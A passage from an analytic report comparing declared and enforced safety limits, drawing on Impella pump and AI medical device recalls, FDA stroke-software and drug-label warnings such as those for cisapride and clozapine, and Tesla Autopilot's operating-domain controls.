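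Hajji and colleagues also describe a patient of their own. The doctors placed his pump under continuous X-ray imaging, with a second catheter marking the tip of the ventricle. An ultrasound scan then showed the pump in the right position, and nobody moved it. The ventricle wall still gave way after repeated resuscitation, and the doctors thought tissue weakened by the heart attack was the critical factor. Their imaging could have been better, because ultrasound through the oesophagus wasn't available during the placement. But the advice to position the catheter carefully seems unlikely to have prevented this perforation.

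*Successful Treatment of Left Ventricle Inferior Wall Perforation and Rupture* (Hall, Raza and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which a 73-year-old man became agitated the morning after surgery and tried to sit up in bed. Just afterward, blood suddenly poured from his chest drains, and surgeons found a rupture where a heart attack had damaged the heart wall. He survived, as did Hajji's patient.

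Hall and colleagues also suggest that a smaller Impella model with a flexible curled tip might have prevented this rupture, though they aren't sure, since perforations happen with the tip too. Many Impella models have this tip, which steadies the pump, but the Impella 5.5 omits it to let more blood flow in. The 5.5 accounted for 11 of the 50 earlier perforations, according to *Natural history of Impella 5.5 in patients with cardiogenic shock*, but that figure can't show whether the missing tip matters unless we also know the 5.5's share of use. The 5.5's design trades a safety feature for performance, which is the kind of trade the Medical Device Regulation permits if the patient benefits overall.

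For some patients the pump's benefit is large. Hajji and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned 360 patients whose hearts were failing after a severe heart attack to a pump of this type or to standard care. After 180 days, deaths were 12.7 percentage points lower in the pump group, or about one life saved for every eight patients treated. The trial counted deaths from all causes, so its result includes any deaths from perforation. Removing every Impella from hospitals would therefore probably have killed more patients like these than it saved. The case for keeping the pump is weaker for other patients. The trial left out people in a coma and didn't cover planned procedures, and Hall and colleagues note that several studies had not shown a definite survival benefit.

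So the FDA had good reason to leave the pump on the market, but this doesn't show that the new instructions reduced perforations.

### What would show that the instructions worked?

The most useful evidence would be the number of perforations per pump inserted, before and after the letter, from hospitals that checked for perforations the same way in both periods. Researchers would also need to know whether doctors used imaging more often after the letter and whether they started giving the pump to healthier patients. If perforations fell without any change in practice, the letter probably wasn't the cause.

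Even the rate before the letter is uncertain. Hall and colleagues cite a registry in which perforation occurred in 0.02% of cases, and an estimate of 20,000 to 25,000 insertions a year in the US. Together, these figures imply four or five perforations a year, so if the instructions halved the number, chance variation could easily hide the improvement. Dividing the 129 injuries in the recall notice by its 66,390 devices gives about 0.19%, nearly ten times as high. That rate implies roughly 40 to 50 perforations a year, and researchers could probably detect a halving within a couple of years. But the notice doesn't date the injuries, so some may have involved pumps sold earlier. Publicity about a recall may also lead doctors to report more cases, which would make effective instructions seem ineffective.

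Published work on the pump doesn't supply the missing information. In August 2026, more than two years after the recall, *Natural history of Impella 5.5 in patients with cardiogenic shock* still cited the 50 reports from 2009 to 2021.

Meanwhile, Abiomed has continued to issue new instructions for other faults. Before the perforation letter, it had already warned surgeons to stop the pump before repositioning it, because its blades could strike an artificial heart valve. The FDA linked that problem to four deaths, Fierce Biotech reports. Two more corrections followed in 2026, both in Class I:

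- In January Abiomed warned that a pressure sensor in its right-sided pumps could drift and make the screen show the wrong blood flow. The FDA's *Heart Pump Correction* records 22 serious injuries and no deaths. Clinicians are to rely on a printed table instead of the display. The table gives only a range for each pump setting, which for one model at level 4 runs from 0.7 to 2.3 litres a minute.
- In May it warned that a software error could make the controller restart, stopping the pump for up to 75 seconds. The FDA's *Heart Pump Controller Correction* records one death and two serious injuries. Swapping the controller for another doesn't help, because the replacement has the same error. Abiomed is preparing a software update.

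These corrections concern different faults, so they aren't evidence that the perforation instructions failed. But they give hospital staff more to remember about the same family of pumps, and staff follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows. Unlike perforation, the sensor drift and controller crashes are malfunctions, not a risk inherent in pumping blood, and the instructions only help staff work around them. The controller notice describes its instructions as a temporary measure until the repair is ready, but the sensor notice doesn't mention a repair.

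### Recalls of AI devices

The most cited recall figures for medical devices that use AI come from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published by Lee, Kramer and colleagues in August 2025. They matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Seventy-nine of those events (43.4%) came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the share for comparable devices in general. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

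Nearly all the devices had reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a prospective test on people. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, although the study can't show that missing tests caused the faults.

The total of 182 counts one recall of three devices as three events, so it exceeds the number of separate problems. But Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so they may have missed many repairs. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

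The causes of these recalls are better documented than the remedies. Chen and colleagues used the root cause recorded for each recall. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, grouped recalls by the reasons in the FDA's database. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, instead looked at the problems people had reported about each device in American and European records.

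| Study | AI devices examined | Recalls | Software | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 | 75 recalls (46%) | 2 recalls (1%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 113, of 40 devices | 85 recalls (75%) | 1 device for labelling alone, 1 for labelling and software |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices recalled | Problems reported for 11 of the 43 | Problems reported for 2 of the 43 |

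The 46% and 75% figures probably differ because the studies used different methods. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, firms were still investigating 23% of the recalls, and another 8% were classed as "device design", a category that may overlap with software. In both studies, faulty labelling rarely caused a recall.

The table sorts recalls by cause, so it doesn't show how often companies fixed faulty AI devices with new software and how often with new labels. The fault in the Impella controller, for example, would count under software, yet the FDA's notice offers hospitals only new instructions until the software update arrives. None of the four studies reports how many recalls ended in each remedy. The FDA's recall entries usually describe what the company did, and researchers could use them to count remedies.

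Ren and colleagues report that the most common problem among the 43 recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. It affected 12 devices, only slightly more than software operation (11) and unexpected output (10), and one device can have several problems. Of the 31 devices with reports of unexpected use, 39% had been recalled, compared with 3.6% of the rest. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found "use error" recorded as the root cause of only two of 162 recalls. Both findings could be right if users often depart from the maker's expectations but companies trace the resulting recalls to design flaws. In that case, another instruction is a doubtful remedy, because users of these devices have already departed from what the maker expected.

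Hospitals can sometimes turn a maker's warning into an enforced restriction. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a hypothetical prostate cancer system that clears some scans without a radiologist. If the maker warns that the system misses more cancers with certain scanner settings, the hospital can switch off automatic clearance for those settings and send the scans to radiologists until an update arrives. The software still has the fault, but safety in those cases no longer depends on anyone remembering the warning. This works because the maker knows which settings cause the problem and the hospital's computers can detect them.

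### The stroke software letter

In April 2022 the FDA tried to limit how clinicians used a type of AI software by reminding them of its intended use. The software searches brain scans for a blockage in a large artery, a common cause of stroke. When it finds a possible blockage, it alerts the stroke team so that a specialist can look at that scan sooner. It doesn't make a diagnosis, and it leaves every scan in the radiologist's queue. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) warned that clinicians might not be aware of these limits. The agency told them never to use the software in place of a radiologist's reading, and warned that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage. It also asked them to check which arteries their product covers, since some don't cover all of them.

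The intended use had always been triage, so the letter restated an existing limit. As BioWorld pointed out, clinicians remain free to use products outside the labelled purpose, so the FDA could do little more to restrict them. It said it was working with manufacturers to make the limits better known.

The software was designed so that a radiologist would eventually read every scan, which gave some protection. But a hurried team might treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear and act before the radiologist had looked. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing under severe time pressure. If so, a letter is a weak remedy, because clinicians have to remember it when they have the least time to think.

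In July 2023 the FDA updated the letter with a newly published study of how the software performed in practice, but left the recommendations unchanged. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* reports that the FDA funded the study, which suggested that clinicians might still not know the software's intended use. This is some evidence that the first letter had not solved the problem, but without a comparable measurement from before April 2022, we can't tell whether awareness had improved.

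The technical limits that made the letter necessary have also persisted. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a review from June 2026, cites an evaluation across several hospitals in which such software detected more than 87.3% of blockages in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, but only 69.2% in the second. The software would raise no alert for about 31 of every 100 patients with a blockage in the second segment, some of whom could benefit from clot removal. The review also reports false alerts in up to 20 to 30% of cases, which can lead clinicians to ignore real ones. To find out whether the letter helped patients whose blockages the software missed, researchers would have to measure how often stroke teams stood down because there was no alert, before a radiologist had read the scan, and whether this became rarer after April 2022. Neither version of the letter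 includes such a figure.

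## Do doctors follow a narrowed drug label?

Pharmacies and insurers record nearly every prescription, so researchers can count how often doctors keep prescribing a drug to patients its label has newly ruled out. This makes drug labels better evidence about declared restrictions than device instructions. The usual way to narrow a label is to add a *contraindication*, a statement that certain patients should not take the drug, though US doctors may still legally prescribe it to them.

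### Cisapride

Cisapride went on sale in the US in 1993 to treat night-time heartburn. It can disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally, and the danger is greatest for people who take certain other drugs or already have heart trouble. For example, the antibiotic erythromycin interferes with the body's breakdown of cisapride, and cyclic antidepressants themselves prolong an interval in the heartbeat, according to *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*, a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health-care research agency.

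Label changes and letters to doctors in 1995 covered a few of these combinations. In June 1998 the FDA ruled out cisapride for patients taking any drug on a longer list and for patients with certain diseases. It put this in the boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. The manufacturer, Janssen, sent a letter to health professionals.

Smalley (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, measured what happened after the label change at two managed care organisations (A and B) and in one state's Medicaid programme (C), which insures people on low incomes. The team looked for contraindications in the medical records of everyone prescribed cisapride in the year before the change (24,840 people) or the year after (22,459).

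| Site | Contraindicated users, year before | Contraindicated users, year after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 24% | 7.7% |
| B | 30% | 28% | 6.7% |
| C | 60% | 58% | 3.3% |

The last column is a rough estimate of the compliance rate in the earlier formula. A doctor might reasonably have kept a patient on cisapride after years of use without trouble, so the team also looked separately at people who started the drug after the warning. The reductions in this group were also minor.

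This before-and-after comparison measures the label's effect only if the share of contraindicated users would otherwise have stayed the same. If that share was already falling, the comparison overstates the effect by including a decline that would have happened anyway. Using two full years does remove seasonal effects, which matter because doctors prescribe more antibiotics in winter.

The comparison can also understate the warning's effect, because a percentage of remaining users leaves out people who stopped taking the drug. The number of cisapride users fell by nearly 10% between the two years. If it fell by the same proportion at all three sites, the number of contraindicated users fell by 13 to 17%. Some of that decline may reflect changes in how many people the sites insured. If the warning did cause the decline, it also reduced use among patients who could have taken cisapride safely.

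### Why other studies found larger falls

An *interrupted time series* accounts for existing trends by following a monthly figure for years and testing whether it jumps when the label changes. Guo, Curkendall and colleagues (2003) used this method in *Impact of cisapride label changes on codispensing of contraindicated medications*, which covered 38,757 managed care patients. The share of cisapride dispensings that overlapped with a contraindicated drug had been falling gradually since 1994, when it was 4.5%. In June 1998 it dropped by a further percentage point, more than a quarter of the 3.6% average over the whole period. The 1995 label changes had no significant effect.

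That last result depends on the method. *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (Guo, Jones and colleagues, 2000), an earlier analysis of the same number of patients, attributed a 15% reduction to the October 1995 letter. It was presented at a conference and had a co-author from Janssen. Both analyses found an effect in June 1998, but the data stopped six months later, so they can't show whether it lasted.

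Weatherby (2001), in *Contraindicated medications dispensed with cisapride*, found a much bigger change at a New England health insurer, where same-day dispensings of cisapride and a contraindicated drug fell by 66% after the 1998 letter. The isolated letter of October 1995 had no discernible effect.

These results are compatible with Smalley's because Smalley's team counted diseases as well as drug combinations. A doctor can avoid a forbidden combination by choosing another antibiotic for a week, but a patient with heart disease has to give up cisapride. Two drugs dispensed on the same day are also the easiest violation to notice, because the pharmacist has both prescriptions at once. So the label probably worked fairly well where the mistake was visible and easy to correct, and hardly at all for the larger group whose medical history ruled out the drug.

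In Italy, even the obvious combinations didn't decline after the health authority issued a bulletin about them in 1998. Staniscia, Romano and colleagues (2006), in *Co-dispensing of contraindicated medications in patients using cisapride in Italy*, found that the share of cisapride users with a contraindicated prescription went from 4.99% that year to 5.15% the next.

### Fewer than expected but more than before

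In the Netherlands, dangerous combinations of cisapride with other drugs became more common, but they were much rarer than expected by chance. De Bruin, Panneman and colleagues (2002) studied 30,051 cisapride patients in *Use of Cisapride with Contraindicated Drugs in the Netherlands*. They counted the days on which patients took cisapride with an interacting drug and compared them with the number expected from how widely people in the same region used that drug. A ratio of actual to expected days below 1 means that cisapride patients were avoiding the drug. Janssen paid for the study through an unrestricted grant.

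| Interacting drug | Days of overlap per 10,000 days on cisapride, 1994 | Same, 1998 | Observed ÷ expected, 1994 | Same, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 40.0 | 63.1 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Clarithromycin (antibiotic) | 9.5 | 34.6 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| Ketoconazole (antifungal) | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Fluconazole (antifungal) | 5.8 | 11.7 | 1.09 | 1.59 |

Overall exposure rose by 58% because clarithromycin had become part of the standard treatment for a stomach bacterium, and many people with stomach complaints were also taking cisapride. Without the warnings it would probably have risen further. By 1998 patients had 45% fewer days of overlap than expected, although they already had 15% fewer in 1994, before the first warning. A regulator would have needed both the raw count and the ratio to see that the label probably helped even though more patients were in danger. De Bruin and colleagues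 add that some patients may have stopped cisapride when they began the antibiotic, in which case the count overstates the danger.

De Bruin and colleagues suggest that doctors may have switched patients from one antifungal, ketoconazole, to another, fluconazole. The warning about ketoconazole came in May 1995, with a letter to doctors that October, and its use with cisapride nearly disappeared. Fluconazole was added to the label more than a year later, without a letter, and its use with cisapride doubled.

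### The end of ordinary sales

In January 2000 the FDA told doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort and to record the heart's electrical activity before prescribing it (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). Two months later Janssen announced that it would stop marketing the drug in the US on July 14. By the end of 1999 the FDA had received reports of 341 patients with rhythm disturbances, 80 of whom had died (Wysowski, Corken and colleagues, 2001, *Postmarketing reports of QT prolongation and ventricular arrhythmia in association with cisapride*). Most of the patients had a known risk factor, but some did not, and following the label perfectly wouldn't have protected them.

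After July, patients could get cisapride only through a limited-access programme, and only if other treatments had failed and they met set criteria (Pharmaceutical Online, *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride*, 2000). The supplier could now refuse to supply the drug, so the exclusions no longer depended on each doctor remembering them.

The label had mostly excluded the right people. Medsafe's *Indication Changes for Cisapride* (2000), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, cites a study of about 36,000 users in Canada and the UK. Recent users had 1.6 times the usual rate of serious rhythm disturbances, but the ratio was 1.0 after adjustment for predisposing factors. The margin of error for the adjusted ratio ran from 0.3 to 3.7, so this is only suggestive. New Zealand kept the drug on the market for severe cases diagnosed by a specialist, and its public funding already required a specialist's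 endorsement. The country had received one report of a rhythm disturbance, which was not fatal. The funding rule may explain little of that low number, because New Zealand is small and its maximum dose was half the American one.

In Canada, the warning sometimes didn't reach even the pharmacist. Vanessa Young, who was 15, collapsed and died after taking cisapride for stomach complaints linked to an eating disorder. Her pharmacist testified that he knew of no particular risk, and the information sheet he gave her didn't mention the heart, according to a 2001 editorial in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Health Canada had described fatal reactions in its newsletter three times since 1996.

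### Liver tests that doctors did not order

A label can make a drug's use conditional on a test rather than exclude patients. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, went on sale in the US in March 1997 and turned out to cause liver failure in some patients. Its label and a series of letters told doctors to test liver enzymes before and during treatment.

Cluxton, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of regulatory labeling for troglitazone and rosiglitazone on hepatic enzyme monitoring*, checked the insurance claims of 7,226 Ohio Medicaid patients who took troglitazone. Before the FDA acted, fewer than 9% had a liver enzyme test before starting the drug. That share rose to 14% after two letters in late 1997 and later peaked at about 26%. It fell back to 18% in June 1999, when a fourth letter went out and a competing drug, rosiglitazone, reached the market. Follow-up testing was also slow, and it took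 about six months for half the patients to have a test.

At their most effective, the warnings roughly tripled testing, but about three in four patients still started troglitazone without the test meant to make it safe. The manufacturer withdrew the drug after three years and 90 reported cases of liver failure. Better testing would have caught some of these cases, though claims data can't show how many.

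A systematic review by Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues found the same pattern across FDA warnings. Advice to monitor patients usually led doctors to prescribe less of the drug, but monitoring itself increased only modestly and briefly. Unlike prescribing less, which takes a single decision, monitoring requires someone to remember it for every patient, month after month.

### What an average warning does

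The cisapride and troglitazone cases are famous partly because the labels failed, so they may give too gloomy an impression. In *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by choosing warnings by fixed rules, regardless of what happened afterwards. They studied 24 warnings from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US, and compared each drug's use with its earlier trend and with a country or period that had no warning. After the 20 warnings that didn't concern dose, prescriptions fell by 5.8% on average (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 10.9%).

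Most of these warnings described a danger without telling doctors to stop prescribing to any large group, so doctors could have followed them fully even if prescribing barely fell. The size of the fall therefore doesn't measure compliance. The study also left out warnings about drug combinations, the main problem with cisapride.

The variation between drugs matters more than the average. Before adjustment for the controls, US use of the diabetes drug pioglitazone fell by 29% after a warning about bladder cancer, and use of ketoconazole tablets fell by 26% after the FDA restricted their approved uses. Use of methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, rose by 5.5% after a warning about sexual side effects. When the FDA advised lower doses of the sleeping pill zolpidem, doctors moved to weaker pills, but patients apparently received more of them, so the total amount dispensed rose by 18%.

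Morrow and colleagues discuss an earlier review by Weatherburn and colleagues that found much stronger effects in the UK, where prescribing changed by 34% after warnings that restricted a drug's use and by 11% after warnings that only asked doctors to be aware of a risk. Morrow and colleagues think their own lower average is more realistic, because the published studies in that review covered few types of drug and journals may favour striking results. But the 34% figure is arguably more relevant to judging a narrowed scope, because it comes from warnings that changed what a drug was for.

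Canadian use of rosiglitazone fell sharply between May and October 2007, before Health Canada issued its official warning in November. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* therefore leaves open whether the warning added anything to the decline. A simple comparison of 2007 with 2008 would have made the warning look highly effective.

### Warnings that deter the wrong patients

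A warning can also keep a drug from people who would have benefited from it. According to AHRQ's *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, Dusetzina's review found that advice against using a drug in one group, such as antipsychotics for elderly people with dementia, often caused a large drop in use in that group and a smaller drop among patients who were not at risk.

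Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, shows how warnings about a drug can do harm. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* reports that the drug's use in Medicaid fell by 38% after FDA warnings. The study also found a fall among US veterans and projected lives lost because fewer people had help quitting. That loss is uncertain because the projection used numbers from other populations, and only part of it may be due to the FDA because the veterans' health service had also issued restrictions. But smoking is so dangerous that even a small drop in the number of people quitting could do more harm than a rare side effect.

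In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning on antidepressants because children and adolescents taking them in trials had shown more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than those on a placebo. Critics argue that the warning frightened doctors and families away from treating depression, which is a major cause of suicide. Defenders reply that randomised trials showed the risk, while the case against the warning rests on population trends, which can change for many other reasons. The two sides could both be partly right, because a drug can endanger a few patients early in treatment even if a warning about it leaves many more untreated. To settle whether the warning did net harm, researchers would need to know how many young people went without treatment because of it and how they fared.

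### Drugs that pharmacies dispense only after a check

When a drug is too dangerous to sell with only a label but too useful to withdraw, the FDA can require a *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy* (REMS). Under the strictest kind, a pharmacy can't dispense the drug until someone has registered the patient or recorded a test. This restriction is enforced as long as the pharmacy checks.

Clozapine had such a scheme from the beginning. It is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that resists other treatment, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* recounts that soon after the drug's launch in Finland, 18 of 2,000 patients lost nearly all of these cells and 8 died. To win US approval in 1989, the manufacturer therefore set up compulsory weekly blood tests.

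The risk of a severe loss in more recent studies is about 1%, and up to 6% of those cases are fatal, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen. These figures imply at most one death in about 1,700 patients, compared with one in 250 in Finland. Monitoring probably explains much of the difference, though doctors have also had decades to learn how to treat the condition.

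The checks also made clozapine harder to get. About 30% of people with schizophrenia have the resistant form, yet by the late 2000s fewer than 10% of those with schizophrenia took clozapine in 44 US states. Fear of the side effect explains some of that gap, so the paperwork was not the only cause. In 2015 the FDA merged the manufacturers' separate registries into one programme, and within two months it had to extend the programme's deadlines to keep patients supplied (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025). A redesigned version started on November 15, 2021, and four days later the FDA stopped enforcing parts of it, according to a timeline from the manufacturers' group, CPMG (2024).

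Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine* (2024) reports that in November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that safe use no longer required the clozapine programme's training for doctors and pharmacists. One adviser, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, called the approach "punitive and technocratic". In February 2025 the FDA told pharmacies they no longer had to see test results. It formally removed the programme that June, but kept the boxed warning and the advice to test. The FDA (2025) reasoned that doctors now understand the danger much better than in 1989, and that the programme could keep patients from getting the drug.

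So the FDA replaced an enforced restriction on clozapine with a declared one. Troglitazone gives reason to worry, because most doctors in Ohio skipped the test recommended on its label. But they had known that drug for three years at most, whereas psychiatrists had been ordering blood tests for clozapine for 35 years. The compulsory tests also burdened many patients who had little left to gain from them. In *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, the rate of serious blood-cell loss in the third year of treatment was about one fifteenth of the first-year rate. A programme that required the tests only for the first months might have preserved most of the protection with much less burden on patients. Whether the FDA was right to end the requirement for everyone depends on how many new patients still get tested.

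Two other drugs show that checks at the pharmacy or clinic don't prevent all harm. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, can allow a rare and often devastating brain infection. Its makers suspended sales in 2005 and brought it back the next year under a programme that registers every patient and requires staff to ask about symptoms before each infusion. The programme doesn't change the drug, so infections have continued, but patients who need the drug can get it. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, and since 2006 US pharmacies have needed a recent negative pregnancy test before dispensing it to anyone who could become pregnant. Some patients still become pregnant during treatment. The pharmacy can verify the test but can't control what the patient does in the following month. The system has also failed people who followed every rule, notably in December 2021,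 when a change of website locked out patients and pharmacists.

### Which labels change prescribing

Labels seem to work better when they tell doctors exactly what to do. In Scotland, a 2004 warning about antipsychotics for people with dementia reduced prescribing more clearly than a second one in 2009. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* links the difference to the design of the warnings and how they reached doctors, and notes that US warnings are also more effective when they specify an action. The evidence isn't conclusive. Morrow and colleagues found that prescriptions fell by 11% after warnings with immediate advice for a sizeable group of patients and by 4% after other warnings, but the difference could be due to chance. Doctors who rated a sample of drug safety letters for *Communicating safety information to physicians* (2005) judged that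 36% did not make the key information easy to find.

To follow a narrowed label, a doctor also needs something else to prescribe. When rosiglitazone use fell in Canada, it fell most among patients taking it alone and least among those already on three or more diabetes drugs, who may have had no good replacement. But an alternative isn't enough by itself. Dutch doctors kept combining cisapride with clarithromycin or fluconazole, although De Bruin and colleagues point out that equivalent drugs existed for both.

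The cisapride label also put much of the duty on doctors who couldn't see the problem. In the early analysis by Guo, Jones and colleagues, the same physician had prescribed both drugs in only 51% of the dangerous combinations. In the rest, each doctor might have written a reasonable prescription without knowing about the other drug. But the same pharmacy had dispensed both drugs in 97% of cases, so a pharmacist or a computer could have caught nearly all of them. Pharmacy checks may explain why the 1998 letter did so much better than the 1995 one at Weatherby's insurer, since it came with an effort to alert the organisations that supply pharmacies with drug information. It also came with wide media coverage, and the study can't separate the effects of the letter, the alerts and the coverage.

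Insurers can add a check by refusing to pay for a drug. *Association Between FDA Black Box Warnings and Medicare Formulary Coverage Changes* (2017) looked at how Medicare drug plans, which cover mainly older Americans, responded to new boxed warnings on drugs that had safer alternatives. Some plans dropped the drug or made doctors ask for approval first, but a substantial proportion changed nothing, so doctors only had to remember the label. Whether a doctor had to justify a prescription to an insurer therefore depended on the patient's plan, even for the same drug with the same warning.

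## What happens when a vehicle's operating limits are stated but not enforced?

A drug label depends on doctors and pharmacists to apply it, because a pill can't detect whether the patient has heart disease. But a car's computer receives the car's position, speed and often camera images, so the maker can program it to switch off a function where using it isn't safe. Some makers have done this, while others have only stated the limit in the owner's manual.

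### Limits in the manual and limits in the software

A driving function's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, for example divided highways with clear lane markings, at up to 85 mph, without heavy rain. How much the limit matters depends on who is driving. In a level 2 system, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human has to watch the road and take over when necessary. A level 4 system drives without a human, but only within its domain, and a level 5 system would have no such restriction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the US and can recommend changes but not order them, uses these definitions.

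ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the sensors or software aren't good enough for the situation or because the driver misuses the function in a foreseeable way. Under the standard, restricting the function is one way to reduce such a risk, alongside improving the system, handing control back to the driver and making misuse harder. Engineers who can't make lane-keeping reliable in snow may therefore disable it in snow, whereas a sentence in the manual would state the same limit without enforcing it.

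A maker can enforce a vehicle's operating limits with maps that let the function start only on approved roads, or with sensors that detect rain and fog. It can also monitor the driver with a camera that tracks the eyes or a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel. Monitoring enforces attention but not location, and a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is looking at the road. General Motors combined a map with an eye camera in Super Cruise, a level 2 system it launched in 2017 that stops working when the driver leaves the mapped roads.

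### The Williston crash

Tesla's Autopilot is also a level 2 system. Its cruise control keeps a distance from the car in front, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane. On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned across his path. Neither he nor the system braked, and he died in the collision. EHS Today (2017) reports that he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during 37 minutes on Autopilot.

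The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention, which it traced to over-reliance on the automation. It also criticised the design. According to findings quoted by HackerNoon, drivers could use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not intended it for, and Brown's car had let him continue in automated mode for almost six minutes at a stretch. *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, from the European road-safety group ETSC, quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the car lacked safeguards that should have prevented its use on certain roads.

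In 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in a safeguard to stop drivers using partial automation in conditions it wasn't designed for. It also asked them to monitor drivers better, because it considered the usual method, sensing contact with the steering wheel, inadequate (NTSB, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*). Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reports that the other five described what they would do, but Tesla never officially responded. Tesla said publicly that it would evaluate the recommendations and keep telling customers that they "need to remain attentive at all times" (Insurance Journal, *Tesla ‘Operational Limitations’ Cited for ‘Major Role’ in Crash by Safety Board*, 2017).

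Tesla's position has some merit. When an attentive driver uses Autopilot, both the driver and the car monitor the lane and the distance ahead. Restricting Autopilot to a strict map of approved roads would take that help away from careful drivers on any suitable road the map left out. Tesla also publishes figures showing fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on, although drivers use it mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway.

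According to the investigators, driver inattention is predictable. A system that handles nearly every minute of a journey gives the driver little to do, and people are bad at watching for a rare emergency. If so, a maker that relies on constant attention is relying on a level of vigilance that most drivers can't sustain.

### What the regulator found

Unlike the NTSB, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can force a recall. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviews 956 reported crashes and sets aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

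Those 211 crashes support both Tesla's claim that attentive drivers can handle the system and the investigators' claim that many drivers using it aren't attentive. NHTSA concluded that weak controls on a highly capable system had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

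In another 145 crashes, cars left the road in slippery conditions, where Tesla recommended against using Autopilot. This is the closest the investigation comes to evidence about a declared restriction. The crashes show that some drivers used Autopilot outside the limit, but not what share of drivers did, because nobody counted those who switched it off when it rained.

### A recall that added warnings

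In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, acknowledging in its filing that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- An optional setting starts Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With it on, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also turns off the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably.
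- Off the highway, the car demands more attention as it approaches traffic lights and stop signs.
- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week.
- Attention warnings are larger, and on two models they appear higher on the screen.

The suspension is an enforced restriction, but it applies only after repeated inattention. Six years earlier, the NTSB had asked for Autopilot to be confined to the roads it was designed for, and none of the five changes does this. Under the second change, drivers can still use it on other roads but are asked to pay more attention there.

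Tesla can update its cars over the internet, and by January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled vehicles (98.8%) had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla could presumably have sent out a map restriction in the same way. But the update did not turn on the single-pull setting. Owners had to find it in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2024) that he doubted much analysis had gone into proving that the changes would improve safety.

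### Crashes before and after

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. These crashes fall into the same three types as the earlier ones.

| Type of crash | Reported up to August 30, 2023 | With the new software, by spring 2024 |
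|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The fall from 467 to 20 is not evidence of success, because the first count covers years of reports and the second only a few months. A fair comparison needs the miles driven on Autopilot, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software.

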